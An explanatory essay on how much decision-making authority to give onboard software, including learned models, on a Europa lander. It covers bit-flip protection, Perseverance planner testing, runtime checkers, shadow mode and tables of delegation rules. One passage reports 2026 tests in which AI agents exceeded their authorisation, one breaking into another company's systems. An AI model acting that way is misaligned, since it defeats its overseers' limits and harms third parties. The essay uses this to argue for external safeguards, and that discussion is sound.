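When a fast particle flips a stored bit, the effect depends on which bit it is. Learned models consist largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and programs often store each weight as 32 bits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which would almost never matter. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could swamp the rest of the calculation.

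Suppose a model has a million 32-bit weights and each bit has a one in 10 million chance of flipping per day. (This rate is invented. The real one depends on the chip and its shielding.) Without error correction, about 96 bits would flip over a 30-day mission. Only about three of those flips would hit the most important bit of a weight, but one such flip might be enough to ruin the model.

Storing each weight as an 8-bit whole number cuts the expected total to 24 flips. About three would still hit the most important bit of a weight, but each could shift that weight by only about half its possible range. An error of this size is still large but less likely to corrupt every answer. It may also be harder to notice, because the model would keep giving plausible results.

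A flipped bit in a model weight affects every decision that uses the weight until something restores it, whereas a flipped bit in a camera image affects only that image. The wrong thruster settings on Hitomi persisted in a similar way. They had no effect for four weeks and then did damage every time the thrusters fired.

Engineers have good protections against flipped bits in memory. Error-correcting memory commonly adds 8 check bits to each group of 64 data bits, which lets it repair one flipped bit per group and detect two. A process called scrubbing regularly reads the memory and repairs single errors before a second can occur in the same group. If bit flips are random and rare, scrubbing twice as often roughly halves the rate of errors that the memory can't repair.

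Another method is to run a calculation on three processors and take the majority answer. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. This also protects against errors that occur during the calculation, but it takes three times the computing, which is a heavy load for a slow flight computer. It does not protect against a mistake in the model itself, because all three processors would give the same wrong answer.

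For a model that doesn't change in flight, there is a safeguard that needs fewer resources. Before each important decision, the computer can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on all the weights, and compare it with the correct value. If they differ, it reloads the model from a protected copy. A model that keeps learning during the mission is harder to protect because its weights are supposed to change. The computer would need to save a new checksum after each approved update and keep an older version of the model in case the update made it worse.

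### Mistakes from Earth

Leaving decisions to people does not necessarily make a spacecraft safer. Hitomi broke up partly because of settings that people had sent, and NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in a similar way.

Mars Global Surveyor had been orbiting Mars since 1997. In June 2006, the ground team sent an update to remove a small mismatch between the spacecraft's two computers. The update wrote numbers to the wrong places in memory, which corrupted both the limit on how far the solar panels could turn and the direction the main antenna would point in safe mode.

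Neither error had any visible effect for five months. Then, on 2 November, a routine command drove a solar panel against its stop. The spacecraft went into safe mode and turned to a position in which sunlight heated one of its batteries. The power software treated the overheating as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. The other battery couldn't carry the load alone, and both were probably empty within about 12 hours. The antenna was pointing the wrong way, so the spacecraft couldn't transmit its condition to Earth.

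NASA's review board traced the loss to the June update, but the onboard software contributed by putting the spacecraft in a harmful position and misreading the battery's temperature. As with Hitomi, a human mistake and an automatic response together caused a loss that neither would have caused alone.

Onboard responses have also saved spacecraft from trouble that people couldn't have handled in time. When radiation interrupted Galileo's work, the spacecraft's software held it at an angle that protected its instruments from heat or cold until the team could resume control. NEAR's recovery was clumsy and wasteful, but it happened during the loss of contact reported in NASA JPL's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998).

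The errors from Earth that destroyed Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor were also both in settings that mattered mainly in an emergency, so they did not show up in normal operation. A Europa team would have the same problem and less time to find the error. If the team changed a lander's safe-mode settings just before Earth dropped below the horizon, and a fault occurred an hour later, the lander would use the new settings for the first time with more than 41 hours of blackout left.

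## Testing and limiting the onboard software

Engineers can find some mistakes by testing software before a spacecraft depends on it, and limit the damage from the rest by restricting what the software may do. The planner that reschedules the Perseverance rover's activities during the day is the best-documented example of both. JPL started work on it in 2016 and began using it to manage the rover's daily schedule in October 2023.

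### Testing Perseverance's planner

A planner is hard to test because the same plan can play out in many ways. The schedule changes with how long each activity takes, how warm the motors are and how much charge is left, and each change affects the next. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, a talk about testing Perseverance's planner, Reich and Chien (2025) contrast its testing with that of Earth Observing-1 and the IPEX satellite, whose teams mostly ran whole scenarios with varied settings. Perseverance is more complicated and Mars is less predictable than an orbit, so JPL mainly tested one capability at a time.

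The team turned its goals into 154 requirements and covered them with 32 "verification activities", or groups of related tests, according to Parjan and Gaines. (Reich and Chien give later totals of 139 requirements and guidance items, 35 activities and 182 test cases, so the two sources probably count differently.)

One group of tests checked how the planner handled dependencies between activities. In one test, the engineers made an activity fail. The planner had to drop a second activity that needed the first to succeed, but still run later ones that didn't need the second. Otherwise, one failure could have cancelled the rest of the day's activities. In another test, an activity could run only if a specified activity was not in the schedule, and the engineers specified one that didn't exist. The condition was literally true, but the planner was required to treat it as false, presumably because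 a reference to a missing activity is more likely to be a typing mistake than a real instruction.

JPL used four test setups, from the fastest to the most realistic.

| Setup | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's own code | Trying out tests quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All of the rover's flight software | Most of the formal tests, at six to eight times real speed |
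| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and flight computers | Tests of timing and heating |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Whole days of driving, taking pictures and other work |

After each formal test, an engineer checked the output for anything unexpected, and reviewers had to approve the results before they counted towards a requirement.

The team did most of this testing in spring 2022, when Perseverance had been on Mars for over a year. This let the team convert plans the rover had carried out between its 100th and 600th Martian days and rerun them in simulation with the planner in control. The tests used temperatures, battery levels and activity lengths from Mars instead of engineers' guesses.

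Testing revealed 57 anomalies. The team either fixed the software or gave operators a new rule for avoiding the problem. Several of the most serious involved heating, partly because another unit takes over the heaters when the main computer sleeps.

JPL also made the planner easier to check by simplifying it. An early design used a numerical search to calculate heating times. Engineers replaced the search with a table, which helped them prove that every run of the planner would finish. They also developed a way to predict how long each run would take, so that the planner could adjust its commit window, the short interval in which it can't schedule anything new. But they decided the benefit wasn't worth the extra code and testing, and flew a fixed window.

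### Handing over in stages

Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, a companion talk on the rollout, calls JPL's approach "crawl, walk, run". In 2022, the team rehearsed with the rover's twin on Earth, including a first drive under the planner's control. Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023:

1. The planner ran the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing. It started some early or late and aborted one that ran too long.
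2. It ran more dummy activities, but also handled communication sessions, put the rover to sleep, woke it and heated selected parts.
3. It controlled the rover for a whole Martian day of real science and engineering work.

In August 2023, the team held a two-week rehearsal with the twin, planning each day from the previous day's results. The rehearsal only partly met one objective, to keep heating a part during the switch from one plan to the next. More than 150 people took a course on the new system, and a specialist in the planner joined the daily planning team for about six months after the handover.

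The team let the planner reorder activities only after the first release had worked well. Some features are still switched off because the benefit wouldn't justify the work of testing them and preparing the operators.

By January 2025, the team had recorded 25 anomalies related to the new system, including its tools on Earth. The team caught most of them on the ground. One flaw went undetected through two years of testing, until it made the rover reject a plan that the team had activated by an unusual radio route.

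### What a Europa lander couldn't repeat

The project aimed to start using the planner 90 days after landing, but it took more than two and a half years. A Europa lander with a 30-day battery would have to hand over to its planner almost immediately. Even the three short trials on Mars were spread over a longer period than the lander's whole mission.

The lander's team would have no past plans from Europa to rerun, so it would need Monte Carlo testing, in which a simulator runs the mission many times with randomly varied conditions. JPL dropped formal Monte Carlo tests for Perseverance because it had real plans and data, but Reich and Chien say the tests "would have been critical at landing".

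If 3,000 simulated missions in a row succeeded, the team could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000. Running that many would be a lot of work, but feasible. At six times real speed, a 30-day mission takes five days to simulate, so 100 simulators running in parallel would finish in about 150 days. However, the result would apply only to Europa as simulated. If the real ice behaved in a way that none of the runs included, the failure rate could be much higher.

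The Perseverance team could also fall back on fixed sequences with the next plan. These sequences had worked for years, and the operators knew them well. During a blackout, a lander could fall back only on something it already had on board, such as a conditional sequence tested as thoroughly as the planner.

Bugs would also be harder to fix on a lander. Perseverance kept working under the old method while JPL repaired and retested the planner. A lander's team would have eight or nine contact periods to notice a problem, write a fix, test it and send it. A rushed fix might be worse than the bug, since an update led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor.

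A lander could do some of this testing during the long cruise to Jupiter, when there would be time to recover from a mistake. It could run dummy activities, the only kind used in the first two Mars trials, but it couldn't practise digging in real ice.

The team could also copy a tool that JPL uses to investigate decisions by Perseverance's onboard planner. The rover sends a summary of each schedule and its starting conditions. Engineers then run the same planning code on Earth with those conditions to see every step without needing a full record from the rover. This suits a lander with little downlink, although engineers could use it to explain a bad decision only after the lander had made it.

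### Limits outside the main program

Since tests can't cover everything, engineers also limit what the software can do while it is running. A runtime checker is a separate program that examines each action the main program proposes and can block it. The checker can be short enough to test thoroughly even if the main program is too complex to verify fully.

This arrangement is especially attractive for learned models. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes learned software as hard to verify but more capable than rule-based software, which engineers can certify but which is brittle. It proposes combining a learned system for steering a spacecraft with a verified "shield" that checks that system during flight.

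In several 2026 tests, general-purpose AI agents went beyond what they were authorised to do. In one of these tests, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. These results support enforcing limits outside the model instead of relying on the instructions it is given.

The table gives some useful limits. The first three come from Perseverance, and the last two are hypothetical rules for a lander.

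| Limit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource floor | Protects a minimum supply | Plans may not take the battery below 40%, and commands can end a drive if the charge gets too low |
| Time-out | Ends work that runs too long | The planner aborts an activity that passes its cut-off time, and the rover then runs a clean-up sequence |
| Limit on repeats | Stops a program from running too often | A throttle keeps the planner from taking computing time that other software needs |
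| Forbidden action | Blocks an action whatever its predicted value | The lander may not use its last clean sample container during a blackout |
| Default plan | Takes over when the checker has rejected every proposal | The lander folds its arm, stays warm, keeps its seismometer running and calls Earth at the next contact |

Limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. If a checker approves any movement that uses less than 1% of the battery, it will approve 100 such movements in a row unless it also enforces a minimum charge.

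The default plan needs as much care as the checker. Waiting uses energy on Europa, so a good default plan for the surface would have the probe do useful, low-power work while it waits.

### A rejected arm movement

Suppose a learned model on a Europa lander chooses a patch of ice to scoop and gives it a 99% chance of being a good target. (All the numbers here are invented.) The arm would carry the scoop low over the ice in a straight line from (0.40, 0.90) to (1.20, 0.30), seen from above and measured in metres from the base of the arm. One of the lander's feet is at (0.85, 0.50).

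The checker ignores the 99% and tests the movement against five limits.

| Check | Limit | Proposed movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the lander's feet | At least 10 cm | 5 cm | Fail |
| Downward force | At most 50 newtons | 40 newtons | Pass |
| Battery after the movement | At least 12 kWh | 14.2 kWh | Pass |
| Time needed | At most 60 minutes | 25 minutes | Pass |
| Areas people have ruled out | None entered | None entered | Pass |

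To find the first figure, the checker calculates the shortest distance between the foot and the line. The path runs 0.80 metres in one direction and −0.60 in the other, so it is exactly 1 metre long. The foot is 0.45 and −0.40 metres from the starting point in the same two directions. The distance is:

|0.45 × (−0.60) − (−0.40) × 0.80| / 1 = 0.05 metres

The scoop starts the movement 60 centimetres from the foot and ends it 40 centimetres away, so a checker that tested only those two positions would have approved the movement. The scoop comes closest to the foot 60 centimetres along the path.

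The checker rejects the movement and reports which limit it broke. The arm software can then suggest another route to the same patch, perhaps one that lifts the scoop over the foot, and the checker tests that route from the beginning. After three rejections, the lander moves to the next site on its list. If no site passes within an hour, the lander starts the default plan.

The checker relies on accurate information about the arm, regardless of why the model chose that patch or whether the model is a neural network or a list of rules. If the wrist sensor were wrong by 30 degrees, as in the fault that researchers created on NASA's OWLAT testbed, the tip of a 20-centimetre scoop would be about 10 centimetres from its calculated position. That is the entire safety margin, so the checker could approve a movement that hit the foot. A camera view of the scoop would help to catch the error.

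A badly chosen limit can also cause a failure, as it did when NEAR's software stopped a normal engine start. If the lander's limit were 50 centimetres instead of 10, it might reject every site within reach and do nothing during the blackout.

### Safe but poor choices

Suppose the model recommends a patch of clean, bright ice, although a darker patch beside it contains salts from the ocean. The scoop would stay 40 centimetres from the lander's foot, and the force, energy, time and location are all within limits. The checker therefore approves the choice, and the lander uses one of its samples on ice from which scientists learn very little.

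The checker can't catch this because nothing unsafe has happened. To recognize the mistake, it would have to estimate the scientific value of both patches, which is the hard problem the model was meant to solve. If engineers added a second model to do that, they would have to verify it too, and it might rate clean ice higher for the same reason as the first.

Simple rules can still limit the harm from a poor choice. The checker could require the lander to keep one container unused until Earth replies, or stop it from taking all its samples from one kind of ice. These rules would leave the ground team with some options, but they wouldn't improve the first choice.

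### Shadow mode

The ground team can evaluate the software's decisions before letting it control anything. In shadow mode, the software runs during the flight and records what it would do, while people or older software make the actual decisions. The team can then compare the two.

AstroForge, an American company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to test its Solo model on the DeepSpace-2 mission to a metallic asteroid. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that Solo works on top of conventional flight software, watching about 2,500 sensors for anomalies and deciding what to do next. During the test, engineers would stay in control, and the spacecraft wouldn't carry out Solo's decisions.

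Solo would then control a second mission, Autonomy-1. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) reports the company's claim that this spacecraft will complete its mission without any commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket. It would also operate a NASA instrument for studying the Sun.

These are a company's claims about future flights. AstroForge's first deep-space mission, Odin, failed in 2025, and the shadow-mode test is already late. DeepSpace-2 is due to launch with the IM-3 Moon lander. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that IM-3 has slipped from 2026 into 2027, and *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that NASA's schedule now lists it for early that year. If Autonomy-1 keeps its 2027 date, the company will have less than a year to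 learn from DeepSpace-2 before it relies on Solo for Autonomy-1.

In an orbital test by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, a neural network controlled the orientation of a small satellite for part of an orbit (AFRL, 2026). The satellite also carried a "watchdog", which detects when the network is entering situations that nobody has verified, and "guardrails", which intervene near a safety limit. Both ran in shadow mode, meaning they recorded what they would have done but could not override the network. This may be reasonable on a small test satellite because it shows how often the two systems would intervene unnecessarily, but it isn't evidence that they can stop a real failure.

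Shadow mode would suit Europa Clipper well. During one flyby, the software could record which images it would have sent first, and scientists would have weeks to compare its list with their own before the next. A lander would have time for only a few comparisons. Rare faults would be hard to test for on either mission, because months of shadow running may not include a single one.

Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the spacecraft had followed the software's advice. If operators choose to dig at one site and the software would have chosen another, nobody learns what was at the second. And because the software's choices are never carried out, it is never tested on their consequences, such as a collapsed trench or a battery drained too far.

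### Drives that Claude planned on Earth

In December 2025, Perseverance made two drives along routes that Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model, had planned on Earth. No part of the model was on the rover. NASA says Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The rover's drivers normally plan its route by studying pictures of the ground and choosing waypoints for it to follow. For these drives, JPL engineers gave Claude information from years of rover driving, pictures from orbit, and slope data. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the model built the route from 10-metre segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

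The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's simulation of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude hadn't seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the drivers refined that part of the route. On Mars, the rover's AutoNav software could still steer around obstacles between waypoints.

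Anthropic, which developed the model, says the engineers expect this method to halve the time they spend planning routes. That is only an estimate, and two successful drives are too few to show how often the model would make a serious mistake.

The engineers' check of the route is the part most relevant to Europa. They improved the route because they had pictures that the model lacked, and they might not have done so by reviewing the same data again. They also had time, a detailed simulator and the authority to change the plan. A lander in a communications blackout would have only the checks its own computer could run.

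### Standards for machine learning in flight

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which sets technical standards for European space projects, published a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. The handbook offers advice on this kind of software, whereas ECSS standards contain requirements that a space agency can write into a contract.

NASA's general software rules, NPR 7150.2D (2022), show why learned models are hard to test by normal methods. The rules require tests of safety-critical code to meet modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The arm checker approves a movement only if it passes all five checks, so six tests are enough to cover that decision: one that passes every check and five that each fail a different one.

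A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so its code may contain very few decisions of this kind. A handful of tests could meet the coverage rule and reveal almost nothing about whether the network had learned to recognize good ice.

Engineers also need requirements they can test. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a major bottleneck. One requirement for Perseverance's planner was that it remove each finished activity from the set it was considering. Engineers can test whether it does this, but they have no such test for "choose the most scientifically interesting ice." A team could substitute a measurable requirement, such as agreeing with a panel of geologists on 90% of 500 pictures, but software that met it could still choose badly on ice unlike any in the pictures.

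## How much authority for each kind of decision

A mission team can't determine from tests exactly how often its software will make bad choices on Europa, but it still has to decide which choices to leave to the software. The team can start by comparing the likely harm from a bad choice with the harm from waiting for instructions from Earth.

### Comparing delay with error

Let p_onboard be the chance that the software makes the wrong choice, and p_ground the chance that people on Earth do. L is the loss from a wrong choice, and C is the cost of waiting for an answer. If the lander decides for itself, its expected loss is p_onboard × L. If it waits, its expected loss is p_ground × L + C. The lander should decide on board when the first figure is smaller, which means:

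(p_onboard − p_ground) × L < C

If waiting takes one of the 8.5 orbits in a 30-day mission, C is about 12% of the mission. The result then depends on L, for which these values are only illustrative:

- If a wrong choice costs 1% of the mission, such as a minor observation, the lander should always decide for itself. Even software that was always wrong would lose less than waiting does.
- If it costs 30%, such as a good sample, the lander should decide as long as the difference in error rates is below about 0.39.
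- If it costs the whole mission, the difference has to be below about 0.12.

Suppose the software chooses wrongly 30% of the time and people 10% of the time. If a wrong sample loses 30% of the mission, letting the software choose loses an extra 6% on average, half the 12% lost by waiting. If a wrong choice would lose the whole mission, the extra loss would be 20%, and the lander should wait.

How much the mission loses by waiting also varies. The next table gives the largest difference in error rates at which the lander should still decide for itself.

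| Loss from a wrong choice | One-orbit wait, 30-day mission | One-orbit wait, 90-day mission | Ten-hour wait, 30-day mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the mission | Any difference | Any difference | Any difference |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Whole mission | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The same software could therefore be good enough to choose a sample during a blackout but not when the ground team can answer within ten hours.

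Even 12% may overstate the effect of a lost orbit, because the lander's minimum programme leaves about 23 days to spare. If the team had no better use for that time, waiting would waste little more than the energy the lander uses while idle.

### Where the rule strains

The rule depends on error rates that nobody can measure before arrival. A team at NASA's 2018 workshop on autonomy found little consensus among scientists about models of Europa's subsurface, and competing models of the vents on Enceladus. Because experts disagree about the conditions a probe will encounter, they can't say how often its software will fail there.

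A rough range may be enough. Suppose experts think the difference in error rates is between 0.05 and 0.25. For a sample worth 30% of the mission and a one-orbit wait, the threshold is 0.39. The whole range is below that, so the lander should decide. If the whole mission is at stake, the threshold is 0.12, which falls inside the range, and the rule gives no clear answer. The team could then keep the decision on Earth or look for a way to reduce the loss, such as trying a small scoop before committing to a trench.

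The rule also treats a 12% chance of losing the mission as equal to the certain loss of 12% of its time. Many mission managers would rather lose the time than take that risk.

Judging each sample separately misses the risk that the software will repeat the same mistake on all of them. In the earlier example of software that chooses badly 20% of the time, a shared cause raised the chance of three worthless samples from 0.8% to 20%. If one good sample is enough for the mission to succeed, using 12% of the mission to have Earth check the first sample isn't worthwhile when that chance is 0.8%, but could be when it is 20%, provided the check would reveal the problem.

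Finally, silent losses never enter the software's record. If the software deletes ten good observations, its recorded error rate is still zero, and a team relying on that record would keep giving it more authority. For decisions that can cause such losses, the team needs results from a random sample of the data before it can use the rule.

### Three positions on delegation

People who work on space missions disagree about how much to delegate to onboard software. The most cautious position is that people should choose the goals and software should decide how and when to carry them out. Perseverance's planner works this way. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* comes close to this position when it describes systems that "make and act on their own decisions as directed by mission teams", although it also supports some science planning on board.

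One of their examples is NASA's Deep Impact mission, which sent a small spacecraft to hit Comet Tempel 1, about 7 kilometres across, at 10 kilometres per second. Nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit beforehand, so software had to steer the spacecraft during the approach. Waiting for instructions from Earth would have meant missing the comet, so C was as large as L. People had chosen the target, and engineers could model and supervise the software's decisions well enough to trust it.

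People can also set broader goals. The white paper cites a study in which a rover on Earth worked from the aims of a whole campaign instead of a sequence of activities. It finished in 80% fewer days and surveyed 267% more locations per week. But the rover was on familiar ground, where engineers could recover it if something went wrong.

Theiling and colleagues favor science autonomy, which for them includes instruments that calibrate themselves, adjust their settings as results come in and ultimately make mission-level decisions, such as switching to another instrument. But they write that these tools "could not replace ground-based analysis by science and engineering teams".

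For example, a mass spectrometer might first measure a reference material. If the result is good, the software lets the instrument move on to an unknown sample without approval from Earth. If the spectrum has no peaks, the software can increase the laser's energy. If there are several peaks, it can choose which molecules to break apart and analyze further. Theiling and colleagues think this last ability would be very useful on Dragonfly, NASA's planned rotorcraft mission to Saturn's moon Titan.

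They also include software that helps scientists on Earth. In an early plan for the Europa lander, scientists had 8 hours and engineers had 16 to prepare commands for the next day. The lander might produce 70 megabits of raw data in a day, which would take only about 15 minutes to send at the planned rate, so most of the delay would come from the work people do on Earth. Helping them work faster would reduce C without giving the lander more authority.

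Ono and colleagues argue for the most onboard authority. They note that Mars exploration took 22 missions, with later ones building on earlier findings. Since a trip to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, they estimate that the same approach in the outer solar system would take centuries. They want a single probe to do the work of several missions by forming and testing its own hypotheses, revising its plans and reconfiguring its equipment through software. In their view, moving decisions from the ground to the spacecraft is the only way to overcome the limits of communication. They compare the onboard AI to a PhD student who relies on advisers at first and gradually becomes an independent researcher.

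A probe at Neptune's moon Triton might find an erupting plume. It would confirm the plume with more observations, calculate a course through it, check the manoeuvre against safety rules and fire its engine. Ono and colleagues accept that a Triton mission could in theory manage without this autonomy, but they expect it would fly through fewer plumes and return much less data.

Their case is weaker for some phases of their own ocean-world mission concept. The probe would spend a year and a half mapping from orbit, another year and a half on the surface and six months under the ice. A week of discussion on Earth would take up just over 1% of the surface phase, so the probe could wait for instructions on every important sample. Waiting may be harder under the ice. The NASA workshop team assumed that a probe descending through ice or a vent couldn't "pull over" and wait for directions.

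People also designed most past adaptations. When Galileo's main antenna failed to open, the ground team sent it new software to compress its data. After the Ingenuity helicopter's mission ended, the Perseverance team helped the rover work out its own position by reusing a computer that had served the helicopter. Both cases support building flexible spacecraft, but they are much weaker evidence that a spacecraft could have designed and checked the changes itself. Ono and colleagues treat that ability as a longer-term aim.

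The disagreement depends largely on how much better people would be than the probe at these choices. On a world that nobody has visited, the ground team would lack experience too, so p_ground might also be high, which favours the third position. But people can consult other specialists and run new laboratory experiments, which a probe can't do during a blackout.

### Objections from scientists and engineers

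Theiling and colleagues support science autonomy but raise a serious scientific objection. They call the choice of sample "arguably the most challenging and subjective decision", because astrobiologists don't agree on which chemical or physical features matter most in a search for life elsewhere. There are also no established criteria for choosing a sampling spot a few centimetres across. Software must rank the spots somehow, so engineers would have to turn one side of an unsettled argument into a rule, and the lander would apply it to every sample.

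One reply is that the ground team would have the same disagreement and perhaps only eight hours to resolve it, while scientists would have years before launch. If they still disagreed, they could have the lander choose one sample by each of two competing criteria. Theiling and colleagues suggest using measurements that don't damage the sample to decide which material deserves a destructive test. These are good ways to handle disputes that scientists already know about, but they wouldn't help much if the lander found something that made the original criteria look wrong.

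Engineers object, more practically, that NASA has flown successful missions for decades with little autonomy and that complicated new software could fail. The 2020 white paper argues that many of the missions scientists now want won't work with the old methods. It attributes the resistance to institutional culture, quoting a 1980 NASA study led by Carl Sagan that called the agency's use of computer science "conservative and unimaginative". It also quotes a complaint that European projects often settle for reuse instead of innovation.

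This is the advocates' account of their opponents. The white paper doesn't name anyone who rejected a particular proposal or give their reasons, so readers can't tell whether the rejection was overcautious or sensible.

The advocates' own record gives sceptics some support. The 1980 study predicted that automated mission control would cut operating costs to 1% of their 1975 level by 2000. That didn't happen, although the white paper says later experience supports the prediction. Perseverance's planner is a better answer to the sceptics because it has worked on Mars since 2023, but it only addresses their doubts about rescheduling, not about letting software choose samples.

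### Why one autonomy level is too coarse

A spacecraft's authority is often described as a level. The current European standard, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), covers the onboard functions that let people operate a spacecraft in normal conditions and in predefined emergencies. The 2008 version it replaced has four such levels for carrying out a mission.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | Closest example |
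|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows control from the ground, with a few onboard safety functions | An operator sending commands directly |
| E2 | Carries out operations that people have planned and timed | A fixed command sequence |
| E3 | Adapts its operations to events | A conditional sequence |
| E4 | Works towards goals and replans when necessary | An onboard planner |

The 2008 standard grades data storage and fault handling separately. At the lower fault-handling level, the spacecraft puts itself into a safe state. At the higher level, it also resumes normal operations, which Europa Clipper would need to do during a flyby.

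Separate scales are better than a single number, but E4 still covers very different choices because the levels describe how the software works rather than how much harm it could do. A planner that moves a photograph to the afternoon and one that decides which sample to melt could both be at E4.

Other scales focus on who approves a decision. In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), a Level 3 spacecraft handles its own faults but asks the ground to approve its mission plans. At Level 4 it carries out those plans and reports back, and at Level 5 it sets its own mission parameters while people check on it occasionally. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) applies a similar scale to ground systems, where software can take over some of the work without changing the spacecraft's authority.

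Whether a spacecraft needs Earth's approval is the right question, but the answer should depend on the decision. At Level 3, a Europa lander would have to wait for permission to change its plans during a blackout, even just to save energy. At Level 4, it could change its energy plan without permission, but it could also use up its last sample and report this to Earth afterwards.

Perseverance already has different levels of authority for different jobs. It does most of its driving autonomously, but Ono and colleagues note that people on Earth still check its arm movements for collisions. The rover can often back away from a bad route, but hitting the rover with the arm could damage both.

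The NASA workshop team also judged each capability separately. For a cryobot, it rated the need for autonomy high in eight areas, including avoiding hazards and doing science, and medium in three, including placing communication relays in the ice. These categories are still broad. "Automated science" includes both taking measurements at regular intervals, which needs almost no judgement, and recognizing unusual ones, which needs a lot. The ratings also describe how much autonomy a probe would need, but don't assess whether its software is reliable enough to be given that autonomy.

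Ono and colleagues propose a scale for adaptability that engineers could apply to individual subsystems. They point out that adaptability adds mass, power use and complexity, so a mission should include it only where the surroundings are very uncertain. Authority should be set the same way, with separate limits for each decision.

### Changing authority during a mission

The right amount of authority can change during a mission. Topcu and colleagues think the case for a system's safety should adapt as conditions change. A team might trust software that has chosen well on clean ice, then withdraw some of its authority when the lander reaches salty ice. During a blackout, the lander would have to limit its own authority, for example by switching to a site that people had already approved whenever its measurements fell outside the tested range.

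A team takes longer to gain trust in software than to lose it. The software would need to make 24 correct choices in a row before the team could say with 95% confidence that the software's error rate was below 12%. Europa Clipper will make about 50 flybys, so its team could check that many choices for a frequent decision such as ranking images. A lander that takes three to five samples could never provide enough sampling choices to check on Europa. Ono and colleagues think that teams can validate some abilities during slow work such as driving a rover, but not during a flyby, when the software has to be right the first time.

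When the lander has seven days of battery left, waiting one orbit for the ground team's decision uses half of the remaining mission. Even if a wrong choice would waste all the remaining time, the lander should decide for itself unless its error rate is about 50 percentage points higher than the ground team's. If the battery will last for only one more contact period, waiting for an answer might mean never using the last sample. It would make sense to give the lander more authority at this point, but not over earlier results it hasn't yet sent, which could still be worth more than the new sample.

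Deciding how much authority to give the lander is harder at the start of the mission. The software has no track record on Europa yet, but a long wait before digging increases the risk that the lander will fail before it returns any results. The team could set a deadline, after which the lander would dig at the site its software ranked first unless the team had objected.

If the lander received no reply, it couldn't distinguish approval from a broken radio link. It should therefore be allowed only a limited step, such as taking one sample while keeping a clean container in reserve. If it still received nothing, it could continue with low-power work instead of treating each missed message as permission for another sample.

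Topcu and colleagues also warn that coordination between a system and its operator can create new failures. Suppose the team sends a new digging target just as the lander starts work on one it chose itself. If the software combines the two plans, it might move the arm to the new site but keep the force limit for the old one. To reduce this risk, each grant of authority could have a start time, an end time and a rule for unfinished work. The lander could also list the decisions it is currently authorized to make in every status report.

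### Who answers for an onboard choice

If a lander used all its samples on worthless ice, the law is fairly clear in outline about who would be responsible. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and has no exception for decisions a spacecraft makes autonomously.

Responsibility within a project is harder to divide. Scientists set the software's priorities, engineers test it, managers accept the remaining risk and operators change its settings. Blaming only the last person involved can be a mistake. It would have been one, for example, to blame only the untrained operator who sent Hitomi the wrong thruster settings.

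Before launch, the project could reasonably assign responsibility for each delegated decision by recording who approved it, what evidence they had and what limits they set. Scientists would then answer for the priorities they chose, and managers for using the software in conditions where nobody had tested it. An unforeseeable event on Europa might be nobody's fault, but the people who accepted that risk should still have to explain why they did.

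Onboard decision-making only works if investigators can reconstruct the choice. Topcu and colleagues consider it critical to trace a failure to its cause, and note that this is easier when software always takes the same action in the same state. A lander should at least save the measurements it used, its software version, the options it rejected and any limits in force. If it sends only its final choice, the ground team may be unable to tell whether a bad choice came from a bad priority or a faulty sensor.

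### Authority by type of decision

The table gives a defensible starting point for each kind of decision on a mission with long blackouts. Software gets more authority when waiting would do more harm, and less when its mistakes are permanent or hard to see. The exceptions are planetary protection and claims of life, where people should set the limits however long the wait.

| Decision | Urgency | Can the team undo it? | Would the team see an error? | Defensible authority |
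|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a fault or avoid a landing hazard | Seconds to hours | Often not | Usually, but perhaps too late | Act alone, using tested responses |
| Reschedule requested work | Minutes to hours | Usually, if energy remains | Yes, because people wrote the list | Act alone and report |
| Rank data for downlink | Before the next contact | Yes, while the originals exist | Only partly | Rank alone, but also send a random selection |
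| Delete raw data | When storage is full | No | Probably not | Delete only under rules set by people, and protect a random selection |
| Observe a brief event | Seconds to minutes | Not if the planned view was unique | False alarms, yes; missed events, often not | Act within a fixed time allowance |
| Choose the first digging site | Hours to days | Not at that spot | Partly | Propose a site, and act alone only after a deadline |
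| Take later samples | Hours to days | No | Partly | Act within approved rules, with one container in reserve |
| Use up a sample in a test | Hours if it is degrading, otherwise low | No | Partly | Run small tests alone, and ask before using the rest unless it would spoil |
| Enter ice that may connect to the ocean | Low, unless the probe can't stop | No | Perhaps never | Stay within the approved area, with no power to extend it |
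| Change its own goals or software | Usually low | Often, if it keeps the old version | Not always | Adjust settings within approved ranges, and propose anything larger |
| Claim to have found life | None | People can retract the claim, but not easily its effects | Only with enough evidence | None; send the evidence to scientists |
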